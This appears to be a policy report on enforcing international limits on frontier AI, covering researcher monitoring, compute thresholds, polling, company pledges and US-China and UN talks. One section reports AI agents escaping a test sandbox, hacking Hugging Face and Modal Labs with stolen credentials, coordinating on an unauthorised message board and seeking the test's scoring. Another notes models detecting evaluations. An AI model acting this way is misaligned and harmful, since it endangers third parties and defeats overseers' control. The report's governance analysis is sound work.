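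Inspectors would at least have a limited number of people to watch. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate, which is more than the thousands of technical staff at the frontier companies but far fewer than the world's tens of millions of software engineers. A few hundred inspectors could interview each of them once a year. Most researchers would probably stop when the work became illegal and investors withdrew. Scher guesses that the total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, though he admits this is speculative.

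### How much research needs only a few chips

Researchers who ignored the ban would not need much equipment. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 innovations used in two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It estimates from each innovation's original publication how powerful the researchers' hardware was and how much computation their experiments took. About half the innovations needed no more hardware than eight H100s, and about half took less computation than training GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, which Scher puts at around 10^21 FLOP.

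Eight H100s can together perform about 8x10^15 operations a second, so at full speed they would reach 10^21 FLOP in 35 hours. Real programs rarely keep chips fully busy, but even at 40 per cent of full speed the work would take only about three and a half days. MIRI's draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, so someone could legally own twice as many chips and run an experiment of this size over a weekend. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster.

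Barnett's figures could be too low or too high. They leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so a successful idea took more hardware than they show. But the researchers had plenty of chips and little reason to use fewer, and people working under a ban would use them more sparingly. Barnett also studied only published work on pre-training. In that sample, the hardware used for an innovation roughly doubled each year. If the trend continues, a typical innovation will use about 1,000 H100s by 2028, and a limit of 16 would then be a much greater obstacle.

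### Why small experiments may not be enough

The best reply to Barnett is that an idea may work in a small experiment but fail in a large one, or the other way around. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an estimate that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed some of the main innovations from a small model to measure how much each contributed. Together, the innovations they tested improved efficiency less than tenfold. They estimated from other studies that the remaining innovations contributed less than another tenfold, which leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained for models of that size.

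The missing progress seems to appear only with more computation. When Gundlach and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of language model, to the same standard, the transformer needed about one eighth as much computation. At a more demanding standard, it needed one twenty-ninth. They calculated that this advantage would grow to 352-fold at the scale of 2023 models, and concluded that limits on computation could prevent researchers from discovering the best methods as well as from using them.

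This is an extrapolation, since the largest transformer in their experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model. They also did not study reasoning models or other advances made since 2023.

A small illegal group could have discovered the transformer. Its inventors used eight chips that were together less than a tenth as powerful as one H100, and eight H100s at 40 per cent of full speed could repeat all their published experiments in about three and a half hours. The design already worked better than earlier ones at that scale. But the group could not have known how valuable it would become or used it to train a large model.

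A secret discovery therefore becomes much more dangerous when someone with many chips learns of it, so Scher particularly values a rule requiring inspectors to review the code of training runs on declared clusters for unfamiliar methods. A small group could still invent a new method, but it could not use a large monitored data centre to test or exploit it. The rule would not stop a government that had both a research team and a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips.

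### When AI does the research

Interviews, auditors and whistleblower rewards all depend on people being involved in the research. In June 2026, Scher wrote that people were still important to AI research but that AI would probably do a substantial share of it, and perhaps all, by the time an agreement took effect. METR's estimate that AI has sped up Anthropic's progress suggests that AI already contributes a lot, but METR did not measure what share of the research AI did.

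Experts disagree about how soon AI will make human labour unnecessary. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that rapid AI progress would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent. Erdil's middle estimate for the automation of all work was 2040.

Until AI research is automated, a secret project needs both chips and experts, who number a few tens of thousands. After that, it needs only chips and a capable model. A government can then run as many copies of an AI researcher as its hardware allows, on the same hidden cluster as their experiments. This would make the project harder to detect, because it would no longer need human experts whose former colleagues might notice their absence, or who might seek asylum abroad and reveal the work.

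Inspectors would have to monitor what people ask AI models to do and what the models produce. Companies already scan conversations for forbidden uses and could fairly easily add AI research to the list. Convincing a rival country that the scan covers every copy of every model would be much harder. Users might disguise AI research as ordinary programming, and running a model takes so few chips that the scan would have to cover nearly every cluster in the world.

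Governments could instead try to keep models from becoming too good at AI research. Scher suggests, for example, allowing no more than 5 per cent of the training data to be computer code and requiring the finished model to score badly on tests of research ability. But nobody can yet establish the upper limit of a model's abilities, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. Tight security could keep existing models from spreading, except those with open weights, but Scher and Thiergart warn that protection against the most capable governments could take many years to build.

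Monitoring machines raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. Scher and Thiergart also suggest training models to refuse to help anyone break an international agreement. They thought this would probably be feasible for 2024 models after a few years of work, but might be extremely difficult for much more capable ones.

Negotiators therefore face a tradeoff over timing. If they wait for better sensors and more secure chips, they can monitor training less intrusively, but by then AI may be doing most of the research. If they sign early, while a secret project still needs human experts, they will have to rely on inspectors and shutdowns.

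### Privacy and trade secrets

The checks on researchers would be much more intrusive than the checks on chips. Scher's list includes software that records activity on their work computers, secure offices where phones are banned, and searches of their property. He acknowledges that governments could use such powers to suppress legitimate research or persecute opponents. To reduce the risk, an international judge appointed with the host country's consent could approve each search, and a researcher's own government could oversee interviews. These safeguards might protect researchers from foreign inspectors, but they would offer less protection from the researchers' own government.

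Reviewing papers before publication would also face a legal challenge in the United States, where the Constitution protects free speech. American law treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment someone thinks of it. Scher said in his talk that courts have never decisively tested this rule, because the main case over it ended before a higher court could rule. Restricting AI research in this way would be harder to justify, since far more of it has peaceful uses.

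Companies and governments would worry more about their code. Scher and Thiergart expect that in an intense AI race, a country might guard its models and algorithms as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. Yet repeating part of a training run, one of the most informative checks, requires this material. A trusted data centre could in principle compare the results and report only whether they matched, but each side would have to believe that the other had not hidden a flaw in the hardware. Even building such a centre in a neutral country might take years of joint work.

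*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) tries to reduce this need for trust by recording evidence of all the data that enters and leaves a cluster. Inspectors would still need another way to decide whether the recorded work was legal, and the method does not cover undeclared chips. Power sensors and slow connections reveal much less about a company's methods, so governments that fear espionage may accept them first, even though a clever cheat could fool them more easily.

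## What AI researchers and companies have said and done

Inspectors can check compliance only after companies or governments agree to a limit. Many AI researchers now want one, at least in general terms. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That majority includes both people who want slightly slower development and people who want it to end, so it is a poor measure of support for any particular rule.

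Three years earlier, researchers seemed less keen to slow AI progress. In October 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues which pace would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 per cent chose a slower pace than the current one, 27 per cent the current pace and 38 per cent a faster one. Because the two surveys asked different questions, opinion may have changed less than these figures suggest.

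*Measuring the Machine* (2026) cites a survey from late 2022 in which 36 per cent of 327 language-technology researchers agreed that AI could plausibly cause a disaster on the scale of nuclear war. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 4,000 researchers in the summer of 2024. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54 per cent of them saw more benefits than risks in AI, while 9 per cent saw more risks. Researchers who see more benefits than risks can still want AI to develop more slowly.

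*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from universities and companies, conducted in August and September 2025. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks, although academics were more sceptical than company researchers about predictions of explosive growth. Seventeen expected companies or governments to keep the systems that are best at AI research for internal use, which would make it harder for outsiders to see whether anyone was exercising restraint.

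### How the question changes the answer

The most detailed recent polls of the public are American, so they don't show what people in China think. In a February poll, roughly two-thirds of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, 2026). A poll in late September found nearly the same result, with majorities of both Democrats and Republicans agreeing (Labow, 2026). The alarming events of the summer therefore seem to have changed few minds, although the two polls are not fully comparable because Pew counted people who were "not sure" and the later poll did not report such a group.

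People who think AI is moving too fast may still disagree about what to do, and their answers depend heavily on the alternative a pollster offers. The clearest evidence is in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Voters preferred a ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation, but when the alternative was mandatory safety standards, they preferred the standards by a wide margin. Similarly, support for a local ban on data centres fell from 57 to 38 per cent when the alternative changed from data centres without AI rules to data centres with safeguards.

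Supporters of a pause often cite polls that ask about a single proposal. One is *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Three days later, FLI launched a petition against superintelligence. The progressive news site Common Dreams reported similar support for the Sanders bill in a September 2026 poll by the firm Data for Progress.

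*Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) reported on a question that included the main argument against slowing down AI development, which is the need to stay ahead of China.

| Poll | Who answered | Question or choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | US adults, February 2026 | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
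| Labow | 2,140 US adults, September 2026 | Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, about a quarter about right, 8% too slowly |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely US voters, June 2026 | Ban more powerful AI, or have no regulation? | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute | The same voters | Ban more powerful AI, or require safety standards? | 21% ban, 66% standards |
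| AI Policy Institute | The same voters | Should companies wait to build smarter-than-human AI until they can show they control it? | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, autumn 2025 | Pause advanced AI immediately until it is proven safe? | 64% in favour |
| Common Dreams | More than 1,300 likely voters, September 2026 | Pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently? | 68% in favour |
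| Balara | US registered voters, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |

The 82 per cent who would make companies wait endorsed something close to the ban that only 21 per cent had chosen over standards. People tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when they are offered no alternative. In the Fox News question, "careful" is also much easier to accept than "pause". But competition with China does seem to matter less to voters than it does in Washington. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that slightly fewer than half of adults consider this competition highly important for the government, while about 80 per cent say the same of keeping AI under human control.

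CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also concluded from a September 2026 poll that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it. Politicians could probably count on public support for mandatory safety rules, but they would find it harder to keep support for a long moratorium once opponents offered those rules instead.

### The 2017 principles and GPT-2

In January 2017, FLI brought more than 100 researchers, executives and scholars to Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975. They produced 23 principles for AI, including that rival teams should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety, and that AI that improves itself should be under strict controls. About 1,800 AI and robotics researchers signed, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. The principles set no deadlines or penalties, and the signatories,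 unlike the biologists of 1974, did not stop any experiments.

*Getting democracy wrong* (2024) argues that the process kept the public out and strengthened the industry's control over AI policy. It also describes the principles as a way to promote longtermism, the view that people in the distant future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. The public had little say, since the organisers chose who attended and most other people could only sign afterwards. It is harder to establish whether the principles increased the industry's power, because few governments were trying to regulate AI in 2017.

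In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students at Brown University had published their own copy, using about $50,000 worth of computing.

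OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model gave other researchers some time to study how to detect machine-written text. OpenAI lost little money by waiting because GPT-2 was not a product. When it withheld the parameters of GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, in 2020, it was also selling access to the model. It therefore had both a safety reason and a commercial reason to withhold them, and outsiders could not tell which mattered more.

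### Two open letters

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking every AI laboratory to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Thousands of researchers signed it, as did Elon Musk.

No leading laboratory observed the pause. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. Musk launched an AI company, xAI, in July and released its first model in November. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5, but he did not present this as compliance and complained that the letter lacked technical detail.

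*Measuring the Machine* collects the objections to this letter and to a shorter warning about extinction that followed it. Some critics accused prominent signatories of trying to hold back competitors for financial gain. Others thought the letters distracted from harm that AI was already doing to people and the environment. Others noted that some signatories ran AI companies and could have paused their own work. As the race game shows, an executive who refuses to stop alone may sincerely want everyone to stop together. That does not justify starting a new competitor during the proposed pause, as Musk did.

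FLI's second letter, in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists early signatories as different as the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The chief executives of the leading AI companies were not among them. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

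One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said this was not a ban or moratorium in the usual sense but a "proposal to require adequate safety measures", according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. The text does ask for a prohibition, with conditions for lifting it. Violations would also be harder to identify than under the 2023 letter, which a company plainly ignored if it trained a model larger than GPT-4. Nobody could say at what point ordinary work on better models would violate the new text.

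### Scores for voluntary promises

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, which included testing models for dangers before release and protecting model parameters from theft. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and three colleagues scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over 50 per cent. For protecting parameters, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

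A company that scored zero might have kept quiet about its security, which would be understandable, rather than neglected it. But competitors have little reason to rely on a promise that outsiders cannot check. FLI's July 2025 safety index, which grades companies' safety practices more generally, gave no company a grade above C+.

None of the eight commitments required a company to delay or abandon a model, so they are easier to keep than a limit on research would be. Many companies still could not show that they had kept them.

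### June and July 2026

In January 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said at the World Economic Forum that they favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible, according to Finke. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, Axios reported. It disclosed at the same time that its model, Claude, was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code.

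OpenAI made a similar call the following week. Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. In the same post, they said that OpenAI was trying to build an automated AI researcher and that AI might be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. Automated research is also the technology most likely to make a slowdown necessary. Both companies expected to go public that year, which gave them another reason to keep up with each other.

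The next month, OpenAI lost control of some of its systems while testing their ability to attack computers. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) describes how two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype, escaped from an isolated environment. They found an unknown software flaw that let them reach the internet, then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face. Hugging Face contained the intrusion and told the police days before OpenAI realised that its test was responsible. Axios reported that the agents had also hacked a second company, Modal Labs.

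Nolan wrote that the models were trying to get the answers to the test. METR investigated independently and concluded in August that the models' main aim seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test. METR also found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes the pause as covering parts of frontier development. OpenAI also shut down the prototype, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. The pause is the clearest case of a leading company interrupting its research for safety, but it followed an emergency and was only partial. OpenAI said no model planned for upcoming release was involved in the attack, so these measures may not have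 disrupted its immediate commercial plans.

The incident also tested an older promise. OpenAI's safety policy commits it to pause development until it has better controls if a model reaches the "critical" level of risk. Several outside experts told Fortune that the models might have reached that level, but OpenAI had not confirmed this by the end of July. Outsiders cannot know whether a company has kept such a promise as long as the company itself decides whether it has crossed the threshold.

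### What Pacing the Frontier asked for

A week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to "support an international effort" to create technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a pause or for any company to slow down immediately. They argued that society might need more time and had no way to get it.

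The letter had 1,134 signatures on 28 July, its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list from that day shows 267 anonymous signatures. By 2 August the total was 1,324, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* compares the early signatures with each company's staff numbers on LinkedIn.

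| Company | Signatures on 28 July | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Most employees did not sign the letter, though many may not have seen it by then. Senior people were more likely to sign. Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders signed, as did Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta.

Because the request was narrow, people with very different aims could sign the letter. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that many of the signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause". But Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival required coordinating to slow down, and his colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon want an indefinite ban. Nate Soares of MIRI criticised the letter for "softpedaling" the danger, because it mentioned realising AI's potential when he thought AI could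 kill everyone.

Soares is right that the request is mildly worded, but it is still useful because some of the tools for checking whether a limit is being followed could take years to develop. A government that waits until everyone agrees on a pause may have no good way to enforce one.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape its language, so it was not simply a protest by employees against their employer. OpenAI had also signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter dated 24 July in which Microsoft and more than 200 other companies opposed restrictions on open-weight models and defended distillation. The two letters are compatible but in tension, because a limit on frontier AI would be harder to maintain if companies kept publishing models that nobody can recall and letting competitors learn from them. Anthropic did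 not sign the second letter and called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which would also protect its business.

### Whether anyone slowed down

In September, state lawmakers from New York, Illinois and California urged all frontier laboratories to immediately set up a framework for pacing development, without waiting for the federal government (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The laboratories would negotiate the framework together, and outsiders could verify compliance. The lawmakers said this should add to government action rather than replace it.

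Later that month, the four biggest companies endorsed a slower pace if others cooperated. Axios quoted the Treasury's reply to such proposals as "We can't pause". The Treasury's reason was that China would not, and President Trump made a similar argument.

Progress does not appear to have slowed. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November, *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on an index that combines many benchmarks, up from 169. This was above the trend for the top score, which had been rising by about 14 points a year. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before also suggests acceleration. But companies may have begun work on these models before September, so the November releases are only partial evidence of what they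 decided afterwards.

Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a much stronger model for AI research. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants to lengthen the wait and require it of every frontier company.

### Why a common rule might work differently

AI companies have held back when doing so required little sacrifice, when the pause was brief, or when something had just gone wrong. OpenAI delayed GPT-2, Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public, and OpenAI interrupted some of its training after the Hugging Face attack. No leading company has publicly given up its place at the frontier for the sake of safety. This is good evidence that the world cannot rely on each company to stop on its own. *Pacing the Frontier* makes the same point about its signatories' own employers.

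The companies' conduct so far is weak evidence of what they would do under a rule that also bound their competitors. In the race game, a company that would keep a joint agreement and one that would secretly break it both race when there is no agreement. Public appeals for regulation don't distinguish them either, because a company gives up little by asking the government for a rule. A company could make its promise more believable by letting in outside inspectors before the law requires it, or by signing a conditional pledge. Even then, American companies' behaviour would reveal little about whether Chinese companies would comply.

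In the summer of 2026, as Nolan reported, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and US officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But officials had published few rules, and they restricted only access to finished models, so both companies could continue training the next ones.

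## What governments have negotiated on AI

Governments began negotiating over AI in 2014, at first only about weapons. Since 2023 they have also discussed general-purpose AI at a series of summits, at the United Nations, and in talks between the United States and China. These negotiations are better evidence than draft treaties of what states will accept, because diplomats had to clear the wording with their own governments.

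### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks its targets without a person approving each attack. For decades, navies have used guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, and hardly anyone objects to those. The dispute is about weapons that target people, such as a drone that recognises soldiers by their appearance. Opponents argue that software cannot reliably tell a soldier from a civilian, and that it would be unclear who was responsible for an unlawful killing. Supporters say that such weapons keep working when an enemy jams their radio link, and that they may make fewer mistakes than frightened soldiers.

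In 2013 Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator, called on states to stop building and using lethal autonomous weapons until they had agreed on rules. The next year, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty that includes the ban on blinding lasers, held their first meeting on the subject in Geneva. A formal group of experts started work in 2017 and agreed on eleven non-binding principles in 2019. In 2023 the members told the group to draft "elements of an instrument" but left open whether it would be legally binding.

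In 2018 China said it favoured banning the use of fully autonomous weapons but not their development, and it defined them so narrowly that the ban would cover few real weapons.

The CCW has 128 members and works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Its seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Before it opened, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted binding rules and had set 2026 as the deadline.

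*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Russia held up the agenda on the first day. A clear majority of countries still backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen wanted to finish within a year. Over the last two days, supporters of a treaty made concessions on one phrase after another, hoping to win over Russia and the United States.

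| Time | What the draft would have members do |
|---|---|
| Thursday evening | Either "negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a protocol or some other instrument, with the main passages still in dispute |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to spell out existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
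| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Diplomats argued over whether the mandate should say "negotiate" or "elaborate". A mandate to negotiate a protocol would have committed them to writing a treaty, while a mandate to elaborate an instrument could end in voluntary guidelines. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and the final text contains neither. The members gave themselves until 2028, and any one of them can still block the result.

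Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and the negotiations took place in private, so his account relies partly on what delegates told him. It supports harsher criticism of Russia than of the United States, because he describes both countries weakening the text but only Russia refusing specific words in the final hours. ABC News also attributes the obstruction largely to Russia, while noting that the United States, too, wants fewer restrictions on developing these weapons.

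Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that others might view it less favourably. The outcome is a small advance, since the members had previously asked only for "elements" of an instrument and have now agreed to produce the instrument itself. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of advocacy groups, complained of a "watered-down mandate", and Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, said states had settled for talking "for the 14th year".

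### Taking the talks elsewhere

After the conference, Tegmark urged the frustrated governments to move the issue to "an assembly where their voices will be heard" (Future of Life Institute, *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration*, 2026). In the UN General Assembly, a majority can vote to start treaty negotiations. Willing countries can also meet outside the UN, as others have done twice when dissatisfied with CCW talks.

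In 1996 the CCW's members tightened their rules on land mines but would not ban them. Canada then invited any government that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines to sign a treaty the following year, and 122 did so in December 1997. A decade later the CCW's members declined to negotiate a treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Norway started separate talks, and more than 100 countries adopted a ban in Dublin in 2008. Both processes moved quickly because countries that opposed a ban could not veto it.

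The United States, Russia and China joined neither the land-mine treaty nor the cluster-munitions treaty. Members of the land-mine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, so it has clearly restrained the countries that signed. But Russia has used mines heavily in Ukraine, and the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the land-mine treaty because they feared a Russian attack.

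A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers would probably have a similar record. It might still be worthwhile, because many countries could build or buy autonomous drones, and a ban would bind those that joined and make selling the weapons less respectable. The case for a treaty without those powers is much weaker for frontier AI, because nearly all the companies that could build a superintelligence are American or Chinese.

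The CCW's consensus rule lets a single country block a treaty, but the rule alone does not explain the lack of one. The CCW banned blinding lasers under the same rule once the Pentagon had renounced them. Without the rule, the other countries could have outvoted Russia, but Russia would not have joined a treaty it opposed.

None of the proposals in Geneva would have limited research into general-purpose AI. A ban might stop a company from building a weapon that chooses human targets, but the company could still develop the image recognition and navigation software such a weapon needs, because civilian drones and cars use it too.

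### Washington and Beijing

China and the United States have agreed on little about AI, but they have moved much faster than the CCW. Their officials held a single round of talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment. Britain, France and the United States had already made the same commitment in 2022, so only China's was new. The two presidents did not say how either country could check that the other was keeping it.

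AI came up again in September 2026, during trade negotiations between China and the United States. A spokesman for China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism (秦, 2026, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). Days later, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents.

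*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts side by side, and they match almost word for word except in what they call the technology. The White House refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council to an "AI Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title does not mean that the dialogue is about AI far more capable than people. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said both sides had agreed to use the new term. However, the Chinese text refers only to AI, as does *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua.

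If AI agents escaped from an American company's test and broke into a Chinese bank, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Chinese officials might take it for an attack by the US government. A prompt warning through the incident channel could prevent that mistake. But Berkowitz noted that neither side had explained which incidents would qualify or what each would tell the other. Nearly two months later, public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

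The two militaries also planned to sign a memorandum on crisis communication (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). It covers crises in general, but an AI system could well cause one by misreading a radar signal.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described Washington's aims for the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods is one of the safer kinds of openness between rivals because it need not reveal how far ahead either side is. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, that information makes the race more dangerous.

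Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that both presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. This claim comes from Bessent alone. In Xinhua's account, reproduced in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi said that the countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, but the account does not mention an agreement on military decisions.

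| Commitment | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| People control the decision to use nuclear weapons (November 2024) | Yes | Yes |
| Regular dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | Yes | Yes |
| People take part in military decisions that use AI (November 2026) | Yes, from Bessent | Only a general statement that AI should stay under human control |

Even if Bessent's account is complete, the commitment is vaguer than it sounds. He first described a rule for "any military decisions" but then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". A drone strike on a single soldier is not a major military action, so the narrower version would allow drones that choose their own targets, the weapons that diplomats were arguing about in Geneva that same week. A person can also be "involved" in an operation by approving it once at the start.

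The evidence for a broader deal is weaker. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety but doesn't specify them. It also reports that the two presidents discussed superintelligence without defining it, and that they agreed to maintain a trade truce, though according to Reuters the truce's fate was still open. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump spoke against global regulation of AI during the trip. In September, he had been reluctant to add guardrails in case they made the United States lose its lead.

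It is unclear whether the new dialogue has properly met. In the official texts, the governments promised the "next" exchange in November, which suggests that both counted the September talks as the first. When a reporter asked on 8 October for the date of the first meeting, China's foreign ministry referred the question to the department in charge, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. The meeting was still pending on 17 November. The presidents discussed AI two days later, but neither government seems to have announced a separate session of the dialogue by early December.

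### Chips and trust

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers can rent remotely in data centres abroad. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China may buy under licence is the H200, which Bessent called second-tier. He said Chinese companies had ordered few because they were trying to develop their own chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists the chip restrictions among the disputes that the friendly meeting left unresolved.

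Bessent saw no conflict between cooperating on safety and competing for the lead. He is probably right about the military promise, since a country can keep a person involved in launching a major operation without giving up any chips. But an agreement to limit training would require China to show inspectors how many chips it had, while the United States was using every such fact to tighten its controls. Coe and Vaynman describe this drawback of inspection.

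An American president could also offer to relax the controls if China accepted monitoring, a bargain like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But China's efforts to make its own chips reduce the value of that offer over time, and no official in either government has publicly proposed such an exchange.

### Summits, the UN and the Council of Europe

The broader forums have included more countries and produced longer texts, but only one treaty. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England and signed a declaration warning of possible catastrophic harm from frontier AI. The signatories included China and the United States. The declaration was not binding, but the summit led to the *International AI Safety Report*.

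At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, went further than the states had. Each promised to set thresholds for unacceptable risk and not to develop or deploy any model whose risk it could not keep below them. On paper this limits research, which makes it the strongest promise from any of the summits. But it is voluntary, and each company chooses its own thresholds and decides whether it has reached them.

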